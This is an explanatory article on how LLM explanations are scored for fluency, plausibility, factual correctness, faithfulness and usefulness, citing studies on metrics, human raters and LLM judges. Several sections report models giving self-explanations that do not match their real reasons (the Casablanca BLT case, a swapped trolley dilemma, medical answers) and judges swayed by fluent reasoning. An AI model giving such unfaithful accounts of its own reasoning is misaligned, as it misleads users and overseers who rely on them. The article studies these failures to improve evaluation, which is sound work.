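# Measuring whether LLM explanations are true and useful

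## What is being judged when an LLM's explanation is judged?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. People who ask LLMs questions often want an explanation with the answer, such as why a program crashes, why a bank refused a loan, or why the model picked one diagnosis over another. Current models readily give well-written explanations, but it is harder to establish whether those explanations are true and whether they help anyone.

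Researchers have proposed many ways to score LLM explanations. Some scores measure the quality of the prose or readers' opinions of it. Others measure whether the statements are true, whether they match the process that produced the model's answer, or what a reader can do after reading them. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a score means little unless we know which one it measures. The subject of the explanation also matters.

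### Three kinds of explanation

A *domain explanation* is about something in the world. If someone asks an LLM why the sky is blue, the reply should describe how gases in the atmosphere scatter short-wavelength light more than other light. A reader can check the reply against a physics textbook, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

A *self-explanation* is an LLM's account of why it gave its own answer. In a *chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning first, then predicts the answer from text that includes that reasoning. In a *post-hoc* explanation, the model answers first and explains afterwards. Because a self-explanation is about the model, you can't check whether it is right by consulting a textbook.

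Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, doubts that LLMs' accounts of their own answers are explanations. When a user asks an LLM why it gave an answer, the LLM runs again and predicts more text without consulting a record of the computation behind the answer. Sarkar concludes that the new text cannot report on that computation. The premise does not fully support this conclusion, because a model that runs the same network twice might still produce an account that matches how it tends to answer, and researchers can test whether it does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 models and found that self-explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers.

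It can be unclear which of these two kinds of explanation a user wants. Sarkar's example is an LLM that writes spreadsheet formulas from plain-language descriptions. A user who asks for an explanation usually wants a domain explanation of what the formula does, and would find an account of the model's inner workings distracting.

The third kind is LLM prose that restates another system's output. Banks and employers use prediction models that are not LLMs. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a common tool for explaining these models, gives each input a number for how far it pushed a prediction up or down. Few loan applicants can do anything with a value like +0.135, so developers ask an LLM to turn the numbers into a letter in ordinary language. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example written by claude-sonnet-4-6. According to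 the letter, the length of the loan counted most against the applicant (48 months, against an average of about 18 among approved applicants), the checking account balance came second, and the credit history counted in the applicant's favour.

Here anyone can compare the letter with a record. Most of the errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found are what they call plausible falsehoods, where the LLM presents something that helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. For instance, a credit history labelled "critical" sounds damaging, but in their data it could push the prediction towards approval. Weaker LLMs tended to write what sounded right. Even a letter without such errors is only as accurate as the SHAP values behind it, which are a simplified description of the prediction model.

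### Five properties of an explanation

*Linguistic quality* covers properties of the text alone, such as fluency, grammar, coherence and readability. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems, whether or not it is true, and it depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a lay reader, while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

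*Factual correctness* is whether the explanation's statements about the world are true. *Faithfulness* is whether a self-explanation describes what actually led the model to its answer. Both are forms of *epistemic correctness*, which means being true and supported. Similarly, prose that restates SHAP values must match them. Van den Bulck and colleagues also call this faithfulness, but it is closer to factual correctness because the values lie outside the LLM and can be inspected. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) cites a systematic review that calls for such prose to be fluent and grammatical as well as accurate.

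*User impact*, finally, is a measured change in what readers can predict, decide or understand after reading.

For any two of the five, an explanation can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose an LLM advises a gardener to water a yellowing houseplant less, and the plant is yellowing because its waterlogged roots are short of oxygen. The invented cases below are variations on that advice.

| Properties | A case that separates them |
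|---|---|
| Linguistic quality and plausibility | A well-organised, grammatical paragraph attributes the yellow leaves to the colour of the pot. The gardener does not believe it. |
| Linguistic quality and factual correctness | "Root too wet, no air, leaf go yellow" is bad English and true. |
| Linguistic quality and faithfulness | An elegant paragraph cites the wet soil, but the model gives the same advice for every yellow leaf, wet soil or dry. |
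| Linguistic quality and user impact | A polished page on root physiology leaves the gardener's habits as they were. A clumsy note about pushing a finger into the soil changes them. |
| Plausibility and factual correctness | A beginner readily accepts that extra water dilutes the green pigment in leaves. It does not. |
| Plausibility and faithfulness | The gardener finds the remark about wet soil convincing. The model had merely echoed a guess in the gardener's own question. |
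| Plausibility and user impact | The explanation convinces a gardener who already knew all of it and had already cut back on water. |
| Factual correctness and faithfulness | The model treats every houseplant as a cactus and reports this accurately. The report is faithful, and the belief is false. |
| Factual correctness and user impact | "Plants need a suitable amount of water" is true, and nobody can do anything new with it. |
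| Faithfulness and user impact | A full printout of the model's computation omits nothing, and the gardener cannot read it. |

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) largely established the current use of *plausibility* and *faithfulness* in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they coined neither term. They objected that researchers kept measuring one property and claiming the other, and they illustrated the harm with a courtroom example. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than if it had looked dubious.

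Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human ratings of an explanation should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A reader sees only the text, and anyone who knew the model well enough to spot a false explanation would not need the explanation. They also argue against measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps users. They imagine a system that marks the words of an input that supposedly mattered to its answer. When the answer is right, the system marks random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Users learn to distrust answers with marked punctuation and make better decisions as a result, although the marks have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

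Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that people can read is a simplification, so it must diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They called for measuring how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs. Both the distinction and the graded view are still used. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts them when discussing what a check on an explanation must be able to refute.

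Papers define *plausibility* in slightly different ways. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines it as coherence with human reasoning. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes it as people's preference for an explanation based on its factual correctness and logical coherence. Under either definition, a rating measures what readers think of the text, so a rater who approves a false statement still raises the score.

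### A BLT in Casablanca

Chen and colleagues give an example of an explanation that misleads even though every background statement in it is sound. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" A BLT is a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that Casablanca is a large city in Morocco, that most Moroccans are Muslim, and that people there seldom eat pork for religious reasons. It concluded that a traditional BLT might be hard to find because it contains bacon, which is pork.

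A reader learns something true about Morocco from this explanation. The reader also seems to learn that GPT-4 based its answer on pork being scarce in Casablanca, and so would expect the same reasoning on related questions. Chen and colleagues tested this with a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the input that shows how the answer would differ. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. The explanation implies yes, but GPT-4 answered no, even though pork belly is more obviously pork than the sandwich is.

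The text passes as a domain explanation because its general statements about Morocco and bacon are true and support the conclusion. The conclusion itself is less certain. "Yes" is the answer recorded in StrategyQA, the question set that Chen and colleagues used, but they note that it may not match the real situation in the city. A line-by-line fact-check would find nothing to correct, but the text fails as a self-explanation because a reader who relies on it will expect the wrong answer to a closely related question.

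The contradiction shows that the explanation was a poor guide to GPT-4's behaviour, but one pair of questions cannot show what produced the first answer. GPT-4 may have reached "yes" some other way and written the reasoning about pork to fit. Or it may have used that reasoning the first time and failed to apply it the second, perhaps because LLMs can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Chen and colleagues went on to score explanations by how often predictions based on them come true and how wide a range of questions they cover.

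Newer models produce the same kind of mismatch. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Fact-checking helps even less here than in the Casablanca example, because the explanation consists mainly of a moral principle, and the mismatch is visible only when the second question is asked.

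### Metrics, proxies and three levels of evaluation

A *metric* is a rule that turns an explanation, or a set of them, into a number. One that Van den Bulck and colleagues use, sign accuracy, asks whether a letter gives the right direction for each of the three inputs with the largest SHAP values:

sign accuracy = (stated directions that match the SHAP values) ÷ (all stated directions)

A letter that gives a direction for all three inputs and gets two right scores 67%, but one that gives only the two correct directions scores 100%, so the researchers count omissions separately. Over four datasets, claude-sonnet-4-6 scored 98.6% and the smaller gpt-4o-mini scored 71.2%. Another LLM read the letters, and when the researchers checked 100 of its readings by hand, 94 contained no mistake.

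Sign accuracy is close to a direct measurement of whether a letter gets its directions right. A bank might also cite it as evidence that refused applicants understand their refusals. For that purpose it is a *proxy*, a quantity that someone measures in place of the property they care about because that property is harder or more expensive to measure. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with that property, but sign accuracy may not track understanding, since an applicant can misunderstand a perfectly accurate letter.

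Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, organised the whole subject around this problem. They wrote before LLMs explained anything in fluent prose, and the scheme carries over without much change. It has three levels:

- **Real people, real task** ("application-grounded"). Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students use its homework hints and then sit a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations by human experts as a baseline.
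- **Real people, simplified task** ("human-grounded"). Lay participants pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output. This is cheaper, and it suits general questions, such as which explanations people grasp under time pressure.
- **No people** ("functionally-grounded"). A formal property stands in for quality, for example how few inputs a model uses.

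The third level requires the fewest resources, but it is sound only if experiments with people have already shown that the formal property tracks what matters to them. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which formal properties are suitable proxies for which uses.

LLMs have since made it easy to imitate the upper levels without meeting their requirements. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM prose about energy forecasts on five decision tasks and collected 2,730 judgments, all from LLMs acting as readers. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, these LLM readers are another proxy, even though the tasks resemble user studies, and they need to be checked against human readers.

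### Who needs which property

No single property makes an explanation good for everybody. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a study of trends in interpretability research, argues that people in different roles need different things from interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier listed time and expertise among the reasons that needs differ. For example, someone making a decision at a bedside has seconds to use an explanation, while a scientist may have hours.

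A student trying to understand a subject needs explanations that are factually correct and improve understanding. Whether they are faithful to the model's procedure hardly matters. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of asking a model what 5! is. A faithful explanation might be that the model had memorised the answer, which teaches the student nothing, whereas 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 shows how factorials work. They conclude that students need plausibility. That seems slightly off, because a convincing but wrong method would also be plausible, and it would harm the student's understanding.

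A doctor checking advice, however, can be misled by a plausible explanation. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy risk and cites blood counts and serotonin levels, when its prediction really depends on the weekday of the appointment. The doctor accepts the prediction because the cited reasons are medically plausible. Even a correct answer can come with reasons the model didn't use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. Some of the rest may still have mattered, since other details in a case can carry the same information, but the figure is low enough to make the stated reasons poor evidence of the real ones.

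Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that doctors might weigh such explanations as arguments and decide for themselves. This works when the doctor can check each argument against the patient's record, but less well when the doctor is in a hurry or wants to know whether to trust the model with the next patient. The relevant user impact in those cases is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the model's correct answers and rejecting its incorrect ones.

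Persuasive prose doesn't help a developer and can distract or mislead them. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists debugging among the main reasons for wanting explanations. Debugging requires faithful explanations, because a developer who believes a false account of a failure will fix the wrong thing. The developer also needs explanations that help predict which other inputs will fail.

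An auditor also needs explanations to be faithful across many cases. European law gives people affected by certain high-risk automated decisions a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation", and an average score can hide who receives a bad one. In one of Van den Bulck and colleagues' datasets, about employees whom a model had marked as likely to leave, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the letters correctly described whether the most important input counted for or against the employee in 70% of the men's cases and 37% of the women's.

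## What do fluency scores, ratings and LLM judges measure?

A letter that gets the effect of someone's work experience backwards can be as well written as a correct one. Whether a score reflects the mistake depends on the scoring method. Researchers usually compare generated explanations with a human-written text, or ask people or an LLM to rate them.

### Counting shared words

BLEU (2002) was a tool for grading machine translation, and ROUGE (2004) was a tool for grading summaries. Both compare a *candidate*, the text being graded, with a *reference*, a text written by a person that serves as the standard.

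ROUGE-1 works on single words. A program counts the words that the two texts share, letting each word in the reference match only once, and then computes:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the candidate

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a developer asks why a software patch failed, and the reference is "the patch failed because the cache was not cleared". (A cache is a store of saved data, which can go out of date.) An LLM writes "the patch failed because the cache was cleared", which is the opposite of the true cause. All eight of the LLM's words occur in the reference, so precision is 8/8. The reference has nine words, so recall is 8/9 and F1 is about 0.94.

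Another LLM writes "stale cached data broke the update", which is correct. Only "the" matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1/9 and F1 is about 0.13. Some versions of ROUGE strip word endings first, so "cached" matches "cache", but this raises the score only to about 0.27.

BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length, it calculates the share of the candidate's runs that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄), then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A very short candidate could score well by including only words that are likely to be in the reference, so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty (BP). BP is exp(1 − r/c) when the candidate has fewer words (c) than the reference (r), and 1 otherwise.

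BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For the reversed explanation, the four shares are 8/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, with a geometric mean of 0.87. The penalty is exp(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, so its BLEU is 0.77. The correct paraphrase has no two-word run in common with the reference, so its BLEU is zero unless the program adds a small correction for missing matches.

| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
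|---|---|---|---|
| the patch failed because the cache was cleared | No | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| stale cached data broke the update | Yes | 0.13 | 0 |

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. Words with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. BERTScore compares vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It finds the closest reference word for each candidate word and averages the similarities to get precision. Recall is the same average with each reference word matched to its closest candidate word, and F1 combines precision and recall as before.

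This gives the paraphrase some credit for "update", which resembles "patch", and for "broke", which resembles "failed". It only slightly penalizes the missing "not", because every word in the reversed explanation still has a close counterpart, and one poorly matched word out of nine barely lowers the average.

Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, had four LLMs write explanations for two datasets, with and without human examples in the prompt. The 16 average BERTScores were all between 0.872 and 0.886. Any on-topic English text would score roughly this high, so a reader who saw only one of these numbers might mistake it for a high mark.

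### Asking people, or asking an LLM

On a rating scale, people read an explanation and say how far they agree with a statement about it, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers average the answers over raters and explanations. They should also check whether the raters agree with one another, and a common measure for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

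An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that the raters agree no more than chance would produce.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to do the rating instead. G-Eval, from 2023, is a well-known recipe. The researcher writes a prompt that describes the task and names a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The LLM expands this into a list of evaluation steps. It then receives the steps along with the text and predicts a score. Instead of keeping only the likeliest score, G-Eval weights every possible score s by the probability p(s) that the LLM assigns to it:

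G-Eval score = sum of s × p(s) over all scores s

If the LLM gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the weighted average is 4.1. When a provider hides the probabilities, researchers can run the prompt many times and use the frequency of each score instead.

G-Eval rates text on whichever criterion the prompt specifies. Dhaini and colleagues used it to rate clarity, coherence and structure, so their scores concern linguistic quality. Another researcher could prompt it to rate factual correctness and also report the result as a G-Eval score.

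### One reference can't cover every good explanation

Word overlap suits translation better than explanation, because a sentence has a limited number of good translations, while explanations vary in content as well as wording. One engineer might say that the patch failed because old files survived a restart, and another that the release checklist left out a step. Both could be right, but neither would score well against the reference about the cache. BLEU accepts several references, which helps, but nobody can write down every acceptable explanation in advance. Extra references also don't help BLEU detect the missing "not".

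For example, one of Dhaini and colleagues' datasets, HealthFC, consists of 750 health claims, each with evidence, a verdict and a short human-written explanation. Measured against those explanations, the LLMs' average BLEU never rose above 0.030. They then trained four small language models to judge the claims, adding either the human or the LLM explanations to the input. The small models did better with the LLM explanations. The LLM explanations were therefore more useful than the human references, at least for a classifier, even though they shared almost no phrasing with them.

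On their other dataset, where the task is to decide whether one everyday sentence follows from another, the human explanations helped more. Dhaini and colleagues also report that BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore correlated strongly with the improvements in classification. The overlap scores were therefore of some use for comparing the LLMs' explanations, even though the scores' absolute values were misleading.

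### Raters need to know the subject

Human raters don't require one particular wording, but they can only mark down errors that they notice. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025; XAI means explainable AI) compared raters with and without relevant expertise. The study used 20 exchanges in which people had asked a system about its predictions of credit or diabetes risk. Each exchange had two replies: the system's original, filled in from a template, and a new one written by an LLM. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated both replies on four statements, including one for factual correctness: "The information is accurate and grounded in the given context and data."

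| Average rating (1–5) | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts and laypeople both thought the LLM's replies were more coherent, plausible and useful than the template's. The experts rated the LLM's replies lower for factual correctness, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The laypeople rated them slightly higher, but that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.42), so the safer conclusion is that they didn't see the drop in accuracy that the experts saw.

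The gap was widest for replies about SHAP values, where experts rated the LLM 2.35 and the template 4.55. The researchers had flipped the axis of a bar chart to make it easier for users to read, and described this chart to the LLM. The LLM sometimes followed the usual convention instead and got the direction of an effect wrong. Laypeople also rated the LLM lower than the template on these replies, 3.29 to 3.91, though that difference could be due to chance. Laypeople still preferred the LLM's replies overall.

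The study is small, and some SHAP charts failed to display. Only three experts and four laypeople rated all 20 exchanges in full. The raters hardly agreed about factual correctness. Alpha was 0.018 among experts and 0.036 among laypeople, even though the researchers calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each group. For coherence, it was close to 0.5 in both groups. A single rater's view of whether a reply was accurate is therefore weak evidence.

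*Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of programming questions from Stack Overflow in which LLM answers often contained errors, but users sometimes preferred them because they were well written.

### A rubric measures what its authors put in it

*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) gives evaluators a rubric for explanations, a series of yes-or-no questions modelled on the rubrics teachers use to grade essays. The most basic type of explanation, a "commentary", must contain an action (such as choosing answer B) and a reason for it. To count as good, it must also pass on grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. A "justification" adds evidence, which must be plausible. An "argument" also contains emotional appeals and qualifiers, and must make the writer's stance clear.

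People and six LLMs wrote about 26,000 explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions covered commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and the grading of English learners' essays. Two human experts and GPT-4o applied the rubric to 920 of the explanations and judged few of them bad. When an LLM's explanation was judged bad, it was almost always because it wasn't concise (about 97% for open models and 99% for closed ones), for example because it repeated details from the question. People's bad explanations suffered more from poor coherence.

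The rubric has no item for truth. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity to the model's inner workings because they wanted a general-purpose tool, and the plausibility item measures whether the evidence is consistent with human reasoning. They also kept explanations of wrong answers, so an explanation rated "good" may defend a wrong answer. In the essay task, the LLMs chose the right grade only 47.6% of the time, yet the main complaint about LLM explanations was that they were wordy.

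### LLM judges and length

LLM judges are cheap and fast, and they have more information about most subjects than a lay rater does. The oldest worry about them is that they favour long answers. *MT-Bench*, a set of chatbot questions with human votes on the answers, is often used to test for this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias close to zero (below 0.011) for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench. It also warns against generalising, since it used only one prompt and one way of measuring length.

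The warning seems justified. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of them. Three of its five judges favoured the padded version (by 0.24 to 0.44), Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a judge's susceptibility to wordiness rose from 0.075 in English to 0.250 in Hindi. The two studies use different scales, so their figures can't be compared directly. Anyone who relies on a judge should test it on their own kind of text.

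### Judges can miss a change in meaning

A judge that ignores length may still miss that a claim goes further than its evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or clause order. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for instance by changing "may improve performance" to "improves performance". Three people independently checked which edits had made a claim overreach.

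The researchers tested seven judges, most of them small models. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. They detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", and 21% of those that deleted a hedge. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the overreaching edits. Larger models may do better, but the result shows that a judge can give stable verdicts and still miss changes in meaning.

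Researchers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people. But Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a simple program that looked only at surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could agree with people fairly often by responding to form alone. Agreement on accuracy is also modest. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of summaries' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Even a judge that matched people's ratings perfectly would miss any errors that they missed.

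### Fluent reasoning for a wrong answer

A more direct test is to give a judge a wrong answer, add a fluent explanation and see whether the verdict changes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) did this with factual questions in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 500 questions and got 23.2% right. Ten judges then marked each answer correct or incorrect, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

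When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, it accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and about 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers with the reasoning, about 8% instead of 29%, apparently because it found mistakes in the reasoning. However, it also rejected more right answers, about 44% instead of 9%. GPT-4o's rates hardly changed. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

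Tu and colleagues also tested fluency separately by inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These statements can't affect whether the answer is right, but Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. A judge might reasonably take rambling as a sign of an unreliable author. But if disrupting the flow lowers acceptance this much, judges must be giving smooth reasoning credit that is unrelated to the facts.

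Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar effect with newer models and questions about images. The judges could check each answer against the image. They were shown the same answers with different explanations or none. On average, 14 judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% of the same answers with a plain justification. Explanations built on 41 deliberate persuasion techniques had no greater effect. Generic filler that didn't support the specific answer made judges slightly stricter, so the effect seems to come from reasons that fit the answer.

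Overall accuracy hid most of this, falling by less than two percentage points, because the judges also stopped rejecting some right answers. Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It distinguishes how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones (d′) from how readily it accepts answers in general (c). Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, R the share of right answers that it rejects, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve:

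d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

A lower c means the judge accepts more readily. Plain justifications lowered c by 0.39 on average but did not clearly change d′, which measures how well the judge tells right from wrong.

Two strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although explanations misled GPT-5.6 Luna on a second dataset. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question before judging, helped on average but not for every model. These experiments measured verdicts on answers, not ratings of explanations. They still matter for scoring explanations, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer due to its explanation is unlikely to give that explanation a low score.

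### Do judges favour their own family?

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues were concerned about reports that LLMs favour their own text, so they had GPT-4o check individual rubric items but not make the final judgement of quality. Tu and colleagues tested for this preference by having models judge their own answers immediately after writing them. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers this way, and 61.7% when it acted as an outside judge of the same kind of output.

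Having a record of writing the answer therefore made no difference to the model's judgment. But the outside judge was also Qwen3-8B, so it would presumably share any preference for Qwen-like prose. Ruling out such a preference would require judges from several model families to rate the same explanations, and a separate check of which explanations are true.

### What these scores are good for

Linguistic quality still matters, because a reader who can't follow an explanation gets nothing from it, however true it is. Obaidi and colleagues built a writing tool around properties that users had said they wanted in software explanations. Six practitioners wrote explanations with and without it, keeping control of the content while an LLM helped with the wording. Seventeen users compared the results and were more satisfied with the explanations written with the tool (p = 0.003). Satisfaction is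 a sensible thing to measure when someone who knows the system is responsible for the facts.

Ratings of how good an explanation seems are a poor substitute for measuring its other effects on users. In tests on energy forecasts, Lukassen and colleagues found a gap between text quality and usefulness. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that the plausibility of explanations did not correlate with how well they helped people predict a model's other answers.

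Defenders of ratings also argue that a good rubric makes raters agree. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report agreement of 0.86 to 0.88 between their human evaluators, but they used a measure they designed themselves and had no comparison group without the rubric. Chen, Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. The people who checked their edited claims answered one narrow question, whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 40%, for edits that added a descriptive phrase, a case the instructions didn't settle. This suggests that specific instructions make ratings more consistent. Whether the ratings also measure truth depends on the question raters are asked.

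Expert ratings deserve more weight than lay ratings on questions of fact. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, experts rated the accuracy of the LLM's replies at 4.60 when it rephrased a written argument and 2.35 when it described SHAP values. The lower rating matched a fault that the researchers could identify. Averages over several experts can show which kinds of explanation need checking, even when individual ratings are noisy.

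The choice of question also matters for LLM judges. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had them rate explanations of why a rule system had refused a request, such as an application for public housing. The rules were available as a program, so the true reasons were known. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, and the ratings barely distinguished explanations that gave a true reason from those that didn't. When asked instead whether changing the facts cited in the explanation would get the request approved, the strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, would rate an explanation that worked above one that didn't about 97% of the time. The weakest judge would do so 67% of the time, and finding out which judge was reliable required checking their ratings against the program.

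Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE have a narrower use, which is detecting changes in wording. If an explanation has to follow approved wording, as some legal notices do, a low score shows that the LLM's text differs from it. A sudden drop in the score after a software update is also an easy way to tell that the output has changed. In either case, someone still has to read the text to find out whether the change made it false.

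## How can the truth of an explanation's statements be scored?

One way to find out whether an explanation is true is to list its statements and check each of them against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this into a score for biographies that LLMs had written. Most later methods for checking long texts follow the same four steps:

1. An LLM splits the text into *claims*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
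2. A search program retrieves passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
3. An LLM or a person decides whether the passages support each claim.
4. A program combines the verdicts into a score.

The simplest score is claim precision:

claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Splitting sentences into claims matters because a sentence can be partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

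Human checkers compared LLM-written biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from Perplexity, which could search the web. These models are long out of date, but claims near the end of a text were more often unsupported than claims near the start, which is a concern for explanations that put their conclusion last.

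Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's average score with an error of less than 2%. An average can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Errors are less likely to cancel out in the score of a single explanation, which covers fewer claims.

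A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. Min and colleagues assumed that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions mostly hold there. Even so, of the 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity that they examined, five were matters of opinion, three were the checkers' mistakes, and one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia.

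Explanations often cover questions that experts dispute, such as why a recession began. A checker that consults one economist's book may mark a claim as supported when another economist's book contradicts it. It therefore helps to report separately which claims are contradicted, which lack evidence and which the sources disagree on, and to name the sources.

### How often do the checkers get it wrong?

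Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, tested several successors to FActScore. One of their three datasets contains 5,020 sentences from 380 LLM responses, which they labelled using people's verdicts on the underlying claims. Most of the sentences are supported, so a checker could get a high accuracy by accepting everything. They therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported sentences accepted + share of unsupported sentences rejected)

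Accepting every statement gives 50%, the same as guessing. With GPT-4o-mini doing the checking, the SAFE method averaged 53.5% over the three datasets, FastFact 59.1%, VeriScore 64.5%, and Wang and colleagues' method, ElementCheck, 64.8%. ElementCheck's best average with any model was 70.4%.

In the simplest setup, GPT-4o-mini received ten search results and judged whether each sentence was supported. It accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but rejected only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. That rejection rate fell to 10.9% with twenty search results and to 8.9% with passages from full web pages, possibly because the extra text was mostly irrelevant. A second round of searching, aimed at the parts of a sentence that remained uncertain, raised the rejection rate to 52.0% but lowered the share of supported sentences accepted to 88.9%.

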